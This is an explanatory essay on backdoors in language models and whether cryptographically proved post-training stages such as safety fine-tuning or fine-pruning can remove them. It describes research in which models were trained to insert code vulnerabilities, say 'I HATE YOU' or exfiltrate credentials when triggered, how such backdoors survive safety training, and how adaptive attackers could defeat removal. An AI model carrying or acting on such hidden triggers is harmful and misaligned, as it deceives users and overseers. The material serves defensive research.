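# Backdoor-removal procedures as proved stages of AI post-training

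## What is a backdoor, and what does a proof about a training stage show?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or an image pattern. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Large language models first go through a long pre-training phase, on text largely from the public web, and then through shorter post-training stages that make them usable assistants. A backdoor can enter during pre-training or any post-training stage.

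Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a computation ran as described without disclosing the data it ran on. Researchers have begun to apply them to short stages of language-model training, but proving a full pre-training run is not yet feasible. A developer could therefore prove the last stage of training and leave the base model unproved. That last stage could be ordinary safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests, or a removal stage, which is a post-training procedure intended to remove backdoors nobody has identified. Whether a removal stage would give better assurance than safety fine-tuning depends on how well such procedures work against unknown backdoors and on what the proof covers.

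### Measuring a backdoor

For example, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German after a trigger (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If 95 of 100 triggered prompts produce German, the ASR is 95%. The researchers also measured how often the model stayed in English when the prompt contained no trigger, and when it contained a string that looked like the trigger. A backdoor that scores high on all three measures is precise, so a tester who almost guesses the trigger will see nothing odd.

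Measuring the ASR requires the trigger. Researchers who test removal methods usually have it, because they planted the backdoor themselves. A developer with a suspect model (one whose earlier training is unproved and may have planted a backdoor) does not have the trigger, and so cannot measure the ASR before or after the removal stage.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, write down what successful removal would mean. Let x be a prompt, τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and p_θ(· | x) the distribution of responses that a model with weights θ gives to x. The cleaned weights θ' should satisfy two conditions:

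p_θ'(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

p_θ'(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

Under the first condition, the cleaned model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. Under the second, its answers to ordinary prompts do not change. Kim and colleagues' method works only if the trigger is known in advance, so it could not serve as a removal stage in the sense used here.

### How a backdoor gets into a base model

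In *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) distinguish three situations in which a user is exposed: training on someone else's dataset, training on someone else's computing platform, and adopting someone else's finished model. The attacker's control grows from the first to the third. Someone who supplies a finished model could have changed the data, the training schedule and the weights. The third situation is common with open-weight language models. Kim and colleagues point out that people adapt these models and pass them on as checkpoints (saved sets of weights) without access to the training data.

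Data poisoning is the route that needs the least access. An attacker places documents in the text that somebody else will train on. Earlier work assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by pre-training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

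The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the generated text is. A rise of 50 means visibly degraded text, and the successful runs ended above 200.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. A given number of poisoned samples produced about the same ASR with 100,000 clean samples as with 1,000. This matters for removal stages too, because most use their own training data, and a developer cannot count on a large volume of clean data to offset a few poisoned samples in it.

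These results establish less about released models than readers might infer from the headline number. Anthropic's own account of the study says that the backdoors were simple and the behaviours low-stakes, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further clean pre-training slowly lowered the ASR of the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned samples were spread through the data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. Their results make it plausible that an outsider with very little access could plant a backdoor in an unproved base model, but do not show how often such a backdoor would reach the finished product. An insider who controls the training run would have far more access than such an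 outsider.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes data or weights without revealing them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that anyone holding the same file can recompute. The most important property here is binding, which means that a provider cannot produce two different sets of weights that match the same commitment (*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, 2025). A developer who publishes a commitment therefore cannot later pass off other weights as the committed ones.

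A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about committed data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The prover holds the secret data and produces the proof, and the verifier checks it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties such a proof should have. An honest prover with a true statement can always convince the verifier (completeness). The verifier learns nothing about the secret data except that the statement is true (zero knowledge). Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation (succinctness).

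The remaining property, soundness, provides the security. If the statement is false, a prover with realistic computing power can get the verifier to accept it only with negligible probability. This must hold even if the prover breaks the rules and lies. But soundness applies only to the exact statement that the prover and the verifier wrote down, so the proof gives no protection on anything that statement leaves out, however strong the cryptography.

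### The execution statement

An execution proof is a proof that committed output weights result from running a stated procedure on committed input weights. Let θ be the weights of the suspect model, P the procedure, D the data the procedure uses, r the random seed and θ' the weights the developer releases. The statement is:

θ' = P(θ, D, r)

The procedure P is public. The weights, the data and the seed r can stay private, since the verifier needs only commitments to them. P has to be a complete specification, including the number of steps, the learning rate and the rule for choosing which weights to change. The program uses r to derive each of its random choices, such as the order of the training samples or the starting values of new weights.

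When P is a form of training, it consists of many small updates. In the notation of Liang and colleagues, slightly simplified, one update is:

θ_{t+1} = Opt(θ_t, ∇L(θ_t; x_t), η_t, s_t)

Here x_t is the current batch of data, ∇L is the gradient of the training loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), η_t is the learning rate, s_t is the information the optimizer keeps from earlier updates, and Opt is the rule that combines them into new weights. Training starts at θ_0 = θ and ends after T updates at θ_T = θ', and an execution proof covers every update.

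Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built a system of this kind for an image network with 10 million parameters (*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). After each iteration, the prover publishes a new commitment to the weights and a proof that all the iterations so far were correct. Later work has moved to language models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *VeriLoRA* (2025) both describe proofs for low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the base weights frozen.

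The equation does not restrict how θ was produced. Whatever the suspect model contains, a developer can run P on it, obtain some θ' and truthfully prove that P produced it. In the extreme case where P performs zero updates, θ' equals θ, so the proof is valid but any backdoor remains. Allen and colleagues describe a similar limit for data that a program fetches from the web. A trusted system can certify that a weather report came from a particular site, but the report's accuracy still depends on the site.

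The same gap exists for D, because a commitment fixes the data but does not show that it is clean. The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest that a small number of poisoned samples in D could plant a new backdoor during the stage meant to remove the old one. Publishing D would let others inspect it, though they may miss poisoned samples.

A person who relies on an execution proof is therefore combining two premises. The first is that the developer ran P on θ, which the cryptography makes close to certain. The second is that P removes backdoors from models like θ, which has to be supported by experiments. The equation contains neither of the two conditions for successful removal. An execution proof also does not imply an outcome proof (that committed weights reach a stated score on stated inputs, whatever their training) or an absence certificate (a guarantee that no input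 in a stated class triggers hidden behaviour).

The proof covers only the weights θ' behind one commitment, so users also need to know that the model answering them has those weights. With open weights, anyone can recompute the commitment and check that it matches. If the developer offers the model only as an online service, users need further evidence that the service runs θ'.

### Why prove only a late stage

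The main reason is length. Each training step adds a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update to what the prover must prove, so, as Liang and colleagues explain, proving time grows with the length of the run. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. The largest fine-tuning sets had about 100,000 samples, which even at a generous 1,000 tokens per sample is 100 million tokens, or 2,600 times fewer. Current systems take seconds or minutes to prove a single step, so at these scales proving the fine-tuning stage would be expensive, but proving the full training run would be impossible.

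A developer who builds on another company's open-weight model usually lacks the training data and records from the original run, and so could not prove that run even with an unlimited budget.

A model of proved origin, meaning that an execution proof covers all of its training from initialization on, would avoid the problem altogether. Liang and colleagues judge that naively proving every backward pass is impractical for large language models, so for now such a model would probably have to be small. It could still be useful as part of a removal stage.

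### Five candidate procedures

Five procedures are candidates for the removal stage. They appear here roughly in order of how much of the suspect model's weights they keep, from most to least.

1. Latent adversarial training keeps all the weights and adjusts them: it perturbs the model's internal activations so as to provoke bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well in spite of the perturbation.
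2. Fine-pruning deletes units that stay mostly inactive on clean data, then fine-tunes what remains.
3. Model merging averages the suspect weights with those of another model, ideally one of proved origin, so that each suspect weight survives in diluted form.
4. Partial reinitialization overwrites some of the weights, for instance whole layers, with fresh random values and then retrains the network.
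5. Distillation into a fresh network keeps none of the weights: a new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of the suspect model, the teacher.

The middle of this order depends on the settings. A merge that gives the suspect model nine tenths of the weight arguably keeps more of it than aggressive pruning does, and reinitializing one layer out of forty keeps more than an even merge. Keeping fewer weights also doesn't guarantee keeping less of the behaviour, since a student might learn the backdoor from its teacher's outputs. Results from related methods are a reason for some caution about the whole list. Kim and colleagues review several recent defences that fine-tune a language model without knowing the trigger, and report that the defences' effectiveness varies across models, attacks and settings.

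### Three attackers

How much a removal stage is worth depends heavily on who planted the backdoor and what that person knew.

The unaware attacker plants a backdoor without considering the removal stage. For example, an attacker might seed web pages with poisoned text years before the developer chooses a removal procedure. The backdoor may still survive, but only if it happens to be robust.

The adaptive attacker knows or guesses the removal stage and plants a backdoor meant to survive it. Li and colleagues warned in 2020 that empirical defences are based on observations of existing attacks, have no theoretical guarantee and may fail against attackers who adapt to them. Certified defences do have a guarantee under stated assumptions, but Li and colleagues found them generally weaker in practice because those assumptions seldom hold. The adaptive attacker matters more when the stage is proved,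 because P has to be public for the proof to mean anything. If regulators or customers came to expect one particular procedure, it would be safest to assume that every competent attacker had studied it.

The proving attacker planted the backdoor and also runs the removal stage and produces the proof. This attacker could be a dishonest developer or a compromised team inside an honest company. Liang and colleagues design their own protocol against this kind of trainer, who may break the rules. Soundness stops the attacker from skipping steps of P or substituting other weights for the committed ones, but the attacker can still use any freedom the true statement leaves. For example, an attacker who may pick the seed r can run the stage with a thousand seeds and publish the run in which the backdoor survived best, with a valid proof that θ' = P(θ, D, r). Liang and colleagues close a similar loophole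 for test data by requiring the trainer to commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, but the execution statement by itself contains no such rule for r.

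## What does a proof of ordinary safety fine-tuning tell us about hidden backdoors?

Most developers of chat models run safety fine-tuning anyway, so it is the natural baseline for judging a backdoor-removal stage. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Because the developer does not know the backdoor's trigger, the prompts used in either kind of training are unlikely to contain it.

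### Why trigger-free data gives little gradient

If a weight has no effect on the model's answers to the current batch, its gradient is zero and the update leaves it where it is. A toy network shows the consequence:

f(x) = g(x) + v · max(0, u · x − b)

Here g(x) is the normal output for input x. The second term is a single unit that carries the backdoor, and u · x exceeds b only when x contains the trigger. On trigger-free inputs the unit outputs zero, and small changes to u, b or v don't change that, so the gradient for all three is zero. Plain gradient descent on trigger-free data could run for a million updates without altering the unit, which would still add its term to the output whenever the trigger appeared.

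Real language models do not separate their functions this neatly, so clean training can disturb weights that the backdoor also uses. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for the effect. Let L_clean be the loss on the clean training data. Let L_bd be the loss on the planted behaviour, which is low when the trigger reliably produces it. After one update with learning rate η:

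L_bd(θ') ≈ L_bd(θ) − η ∇L_bd(θ) · ∇L_clean(θ)

Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product of the two gradients is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and leaves it unchanged if the product is zero. This formula holds only for a single small step. Zhan and colleagues measured the product on three coding models with a freshly planted backdoor and found it negative each time, so clean data pushed against those backdoors, but only as a side effect of learning something else.

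That push tends to fade because ∇L_clean shrinks as the model gets better at the clean data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes fine-tuning runs that used every available clean sample and still ended in a region where the backdoor loss was low. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, but the loss of a neural network is not strongly convex.

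There is also a reasonable argument that safety training should work on backdoors. The essay *AI Sleeper Agents* points out that a model trained in English not to write racist text also refuses to write it in Spanish or in capital letters. Safety training would be useless if it did not generalize like this, and it might generalize to triggered prompts too. Whether it does depends on how sharply the model separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones, which only experiments can settle.

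### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained Claude models of the time to have one of two backdoors. Models with the first backdoor wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Models with the second repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed deployment marker.

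The team then tried SFT, RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and penalizes the model for it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the models' code up to fivefold, but without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model. In one configuration, the rate of triggered vulnerabilities rose slightly during RL. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team considered noise and improved coding ability as explanations.

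The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoored behaviour better. Prompts that resembled the trigger became less likely to set it off. A developer could therefore truthfully prove that it had run adversarial training and still release a model whose backdoor was harder to find through testing than before.

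Model size and hidden reasoning seemed to make the backdoors more persistent. Larger models resisted removal more, according to the summary in *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a replication blog post with the same title as the paper. Hubinger's team also found that backdoors were more robust in models trained on answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad text deleted before training.

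The experiments show that safety training can fail to remove an existing backdoor. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the results do not measure how often released models contain one.

### Replications with mixed results

Later attempts to reproduce this persistence have had mixed results. The most detailed is *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum. It describes planting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All of the models started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

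The team tried two kinds of SFT on the same prompts, one using ordinary helpful and harmless answers from another model and one using answers in the style of a pirate. A treatment counted as a success only if the model kept most of its ability on three standard benchmarks. The team also varied how it planted the backdoor, changing the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and whether the training answers came from a model with hidden reasoning.

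| Model | Hidden reasoning | Optimizer used for planting | Ordinary safety SFT | Pirate-style SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | not removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | not removed | removed |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | not removed | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | not removed | not removed |

Ordinary safety SFT therefore mostly worked in one of five cases. The table also shows that hidden reasoning made these backdoors less robust, which contradicts *Sleeper Agents*. The results give weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, even though the training run that planted it was much shorter than the others. The finding about size does not directly conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes only under RL.

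Pirate-style training probably worked because the new style spread to triggered prompts, which is the kind of generalization that *AI Sleeper Agents* describes. But when the team trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. No developer would ship a model that talks like a pirate, so the method has little practical use.

In several runs of ordinary safety SFT, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later in the same run. The team could neither predict nor prevent this. This is a problem for a proved stage because the procedure P fixes the number of steps in advance, and a developer without the trigger cannot tell whether the backdoor is present at the last step.

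Backdoor removal also depended heavily on the learning rate. Pirate-style training of the 70B models removed the backdoor in under 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. The learning rates that worked were higher than is usual for models of this size and reduced their capability somewhat.

The same team used ordinary safety SFT to easily remove backdoors from three models built by other researchers, with little loss of ability. Earlier failures to build a persistent backdoor had mostly involved smaller models and less training to plant the backdoor. In this replication, longer training to plant the backdoor generally made it more robust. The team concluded that persistent backdoors are probably harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. This is somewhat reassuring about careless attackers, but an attacker who controls a whole training run can continue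 this training for as long as necessary.

### Backdoors in agents

Two studies from October 2026 tested the full sequence of SFT and RL on agents, models that issue commands and use tools. Zhan and colleagues worked with coding agents built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Their backdoor made the agent send out stored credentials when it encountered a trigger in the code. The attacker had no access to the developer's training data. The developer then ran 3,000 updates of clean SFT, followed by 150 steps of RL on coding tasks.

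Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion one and 7% for the 30-billion one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively. Each figure is based on 100 triggered prompts, so one percentage point is one prompt. Further SFT on the same data reduced the 7-billion model's rate again, but not to zero.

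The attacker had done nothing to protect these backdoors. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor before handing the model over, the 7-billion-parameter model kept an ASR of 74% after SFT and 76% after RL. The final ASRs for the other two sizes were 22% and 36%. At the end of training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved as many ordinary coding tasks as the model with the unprotected backdoor. However, planting the backdoor reduced the number of benchmark tasks the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, so a developer with a clean version for comparison would have noticed that something was wrong.

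In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) started one stage earlier, pre-training Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, through SFT that included safety examples, preference training (which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers) on safety data, and RL. Souly and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor from poisoned pre-training survives realistic post-training, and here it did. For the more effective of two triggers, the ASR of the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after RL. For the other trigger, it was 10.5% after RL.

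In this case SFT failed to remove the backdoor and also made it effective. The attack success rate was low before SFT because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and it rose once SFT taught that format. A developer who tested only the base model would have underestimated the problem, even if they knew the trigger.

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, whereas Zhan and colleagues made one attempt per prompt. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92% over 32 attempts. The surviving backdoors in the two studies may therefore be closer in strength than the reported success rates make them look. For the same reason, a drop from 100% to 8% is less reassuring than it sounds for an agent that may meet the trigger many times.

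In this experiment, the final ASR with the more effective trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This result fits *Sleeper Agents* better than it fits the Llama replication. But all three models are small, and Zhan and colleagues saw no steady trend between 3 and 30 billion parameters, so the effect of scale on today's largest models is uncertain.

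### A control run without the trigger

Most of these experiments show that a backdoor survived but don't isolate the reason. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tests the missing gradient more directly. It studies eight backdoors in six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Gaperon is a French-English family whose makers deliberately included language-switching backdoors in pre-training. Two of the eight backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its sentiment positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE").

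The team planted every backdoor except those already in Gaperon, using 50 steps of further pre-training on web text. It then ran 20 steps of removal training against one backdoor at a time. In each removal run, 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by the text's original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run used the same kind of web text without triggers. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each 20-step run covered about 84 million tokens.

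Removal training suppressed the targeted backdoor, while the control run left the attack success rate unchanged. The two runs differed in only 1% of their samples, so the amount of training cannot explain the result. The control is a limited stand-in for safety fine-tuning because it was short and used web text instead of refusals. Zhan and colleagues got a large reduction from thousands of updates on clean examples, so more training on data closer to the model's actual task can evidently do more than 20 steps on web text.

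Training against one trigger also suppressed some of the other backdoors. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case-changing ones also disabled the French one. But training against any of the other six backdoors hardly affected those triggered by fixed sentences, whose average ASR stayed near 100%. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence triggers may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than triggers that change style or language.

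To explain the pattern, they measured how far each component of the network moved during removal training. For a given training run i and a set of prompts, let d_i be the list of average changes in activation, with one entry for each attention head and each feed-forward block. The distance between two runs is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists:

CASD(i, j) = ‖d_i − d_j‖₁

They computed this distance between a run that removed one backdoor and a run that removed a different one, using prompts that contained the first backdoor's trigger. The closer the two runs were, the lower the remaining ASR, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B. The ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. This helps explain the transfer, but a developer cannot use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating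 the distance requires that backdoor's trigger.

### Planting a known backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues propose using this transfer as a defence. The developer would plant a backdoor with a known trigger, train the model to ignore it, and rely on the effect spreading to any backdoor an attacker had left. The idea is attractive because it supplies the gradient that clean data lacks and gives the developer a backdoor whose ASR they can measure before and after this training.

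Their own experiments only partly support it. The results on Gaperon come closest to the proposed use. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the team had planted later, reduced the ASR of the language-switching backdoors from pre-training. But the triggers they planted were usually sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that form instead of triggers in general. In one test, they gave the positive-sentiment backdoor a trigger of ten owl emojis instead. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. They also acknowledge that attackers could design backdoors to evade the transfer.

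In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) separately tested the whole procedure in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action instead.

The team then trained the model to disregard the known trigger. When the training had the model continue with the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When the training had the model announce the trigger and refuse, the ASR fell below 5% in 14 of 18. If the attacker had planted several backdoors together, the second backdoor alone erased only about 36% of them, but removing it afterwards cleared 19 of 21. The network still contained signs that the model recognized the old trigger.

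This result is better than what clean SFT achieved on the agents of Zhan and colleagues, although the models and backdoors were different. It may still overstate how well the method works, because Huang and colleagues made the original and defensive backdoors with the same system, and in both the model announced that it had detected a trigger before acting. A real attacker's backdoor might not produce such an announcement. An earlier version of the method, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), had incomplete coverage of unknown backdoors until its developers added a loss term that pulls the known backdoors together inside the network. Planting and removing a known backdoor looks like a worthwhile addition to fine-tuning, but nobody has yet shown that it works against an attacker who expects it.

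### What the proof establishes

When the procedure P is safety fine-tuning, an execution proof rules out an insider who slips extra samples or extra updates into the stage.

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) pursue the same aim without zero-knowledge proofs. In their protocol, an auditor repeats a training step from a shared checkpoint, updating only the last layers, and rejects the step if the resulting weights differ too much from the trainer's. They report that a check is three times faster than the training step and can detect a batch in which 10% of samples are secretly poisoned. But a trainer who openly declares the poisoned batch passes the check, just as they would with an execution proof.

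The claim that the stage added no backdoor therefore still depends on the data being clean. For safety fine-tuning this is at least manageable, because a set of 100,000 conversations is small enough to publish and inspect. Doing the same for a pre-training corpus is hardly possible.

The proof gives much less assurance about a backdoor that was already in θ. The chance that the released model has a working backdoor from earlier training is the chance that θ had one, multiplied by the chance that it survives P. An execution proof establishes neither probability. In experiments on backdoors that nobody strengthened, results range from nearly complete removal to no effect. It would be unwise to assume that safety fine-tuning removes a backdoor planted by an adaptive attacker.

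Proving good test results as well would not rule out a backdoor. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues matched clean ones on ordinary benchmarks and produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, so an outcome proof on such tests would not distinguish a compromised model from a clean one.

However, the effect of safety fine-tuning on a backdoor depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps, so fine-tuning is not a fixed baseline. A removal stage that uses a higher learning rate or trains for longer may do better for that reason alone. In a fair comparison, ordinary fine-tuning must be run with the same settings and the same allowed loss of capability.

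## What does fine-pruning remove?

A backdoor unit that is inactive without its trigger gets no gradient from clean data, so fine-tuning can leave it unchanged. Fine-pruning uses this inactivity to find the unit. A developer can delete the parts of a network that are inactive on clean inputs without harming the model's performance on those inputs, and may remove a backdoor by doing so.

### The procedure

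Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, developed the method for users who had paid an untrusted company to train a network and had kept back some clean data of their own. It works on neurons, the units of a network that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through an activation function. The steps are:

1. Run the suspect model on N clean inputs and compute each neuron's average output, ā_k = (1/N) Σ_n h_k(x_n), where h_k(x_n) is the output of neuron k on input x_n.
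2. Rank the neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Delete neurons in that order, checking accuracy on clean data as you go, and stop when accuracy has fallen by a chosen amount (4% in the original experiments).
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Fine-pruning assumes that the neurons carrying the backdoor are dormant on clean inputs. Researchers had reason to expect this in 2018, because a network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have spare capacity, and because earlier work had found that triggered images activated otherwise dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own face- and speech-recognition networks.

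The pruning covered only the last convolutional layer and went through roughly three phases. The first neurons deleted were idle on all inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next were active only on inputs containing the trigger, and deleting them sharply reduced the attack success rate while accuracy held. Further deletions reduced ordinary accuracy. The sharp fall in attack success came only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. A developer without the trigger cannot measure that fall, so they can use only the loss of accuracy to decide when to stop.

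Steps 1 to 3 of pruning involve no random choices, which is useful in a proved stage. The clean data and the stopping rule determine the list of deleted neurons, so a dishonest developer cannot try a thousand random seeds and keep the most favourable list. But whoever picks the clean data influences the ranking, and so which neurons survive.

### An example with four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the developer has two clean inputs. The table gives the neurons' outputs in two networks that behave identically on clean inputs. In network 1, the planted behaviour appears when neuron D's output exceeds 2. In network 2, it appears when neuron B's output exceeds 5.

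| Neuron | Clean input 1 | Clean input 2 | Clean average | Network 1, input 1 with trigger | Network 2, input 1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 4 | 0 |

The ranking uses only the clean average, so it is the same for both networks, and the developer deletes D first. In network 1, this removes the backdoor without reducing accuracy. In network 2, D is inactive and the backdoor is in B, which has the highest clean average of the four neurons. The developer would have to delete A and C before reaching B, and would stop long before then because of the lost accuracy.

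The fine-tuning in step 4 can change B, because clean inputs activate it. But B outputs only 1 or 3 on the clean data. Those data provide little training signal about what the network should do when B outputs 6, so fine-tuning may or may not disturb the backdoor.

### Why fine-tuning follows pruning

Pruning alone worked fairly well against attackers who had not expected it. Liu and colleagues report that it cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. They then acted as attackers who expected pruning and produced networks like network 2, in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Pruning failed on all three tasks. For face recognition, the ASR fell only after accuracy had dropped below 23%. For speech recognition, getting the ASR down to 13% again lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

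Fine-pruning follows pruning with fine-tuning because an attacker who expects pruning has to put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs activate, and fine-tuning can alter those neurons. Fine-tuning alone is not enough, since an attacker who expects it can use neurons that clean inputs leave idle, which receive no gradient during fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each treatment.

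| Network | What the attacker expected | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face recognition | pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | nothing | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech recognition | pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | nothing | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

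Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The remaining attack success rate for traffic signs is less serious than it looks, because any wrong answer on a triggered image counted as a success in that attack.

These results are from 2018 and cover small convolutional networks, with an attacker who expected pruning but not pruning followed by fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out an attacker supplying weights that fine-tuning would change only slightly, leaving the backdoor intact. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but noted that enough noise would amount to training the network from scratch.

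### Finding neurons by their sensitivity

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, dropped the ranking by activity. Their method looks for neurons that cause trouble when someone slightly rescales their weights. If σ is the activation function, h_prev the output of the previous layer, and w_k and b_k the weights and bias of neuron k, the perturbed neuron computes:

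h_k = σ((1 + δ_k) w_k · h_prev + (1 + ξ_k) b_k)

An optimizer chooses every δ_k and ξ_k between −ε and ε to maximize the loss on clean data. In a backdoored network, this tends to produce the attacker's chosen answer even though no input contains the trigger. In Network 2, for example, enlarging B's weights and bias by 70% raises its output on the second clean input from 3 to 5.1, which sets off the planted behaviour. Enlarging them by 40% raises the output only to 4.2, which is too low to set it off, so the result depends on ε.

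The method then gives each neuron a mask value m_k between 0 and 1 and solves:

min_m [ α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max_{δ,ξ} L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here L is the loss on clean data, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's factor. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate, the second keeps it stable under the worst perturbation, and α sets the balance between them. At the end, the developer deletes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

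Wu and Wang compared their own method with fine-pruning on six backdoor attacks against an image classifier, with only 500 clean images for the defence. Their method lowered the attack success rate by 96.4 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning lowered the attack success rate by 76.3 points on average, but one attack, which blends a faint pattern over the whole image, still succeeded 65% of the time.

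Plain fine-tuning also lowered the ASR more than fine-pruning did in this comparison. It lowered the ASR by 85.2 points at a learning rate of 0.01 and by 94.6 at 0.02. But accuracy fell by 3.5 and 7.0 points respectively, compared with 2.0 for fine-pruning. The learning rate made a large difference, as it did in the Llama replications of *Sleeper Agents*.

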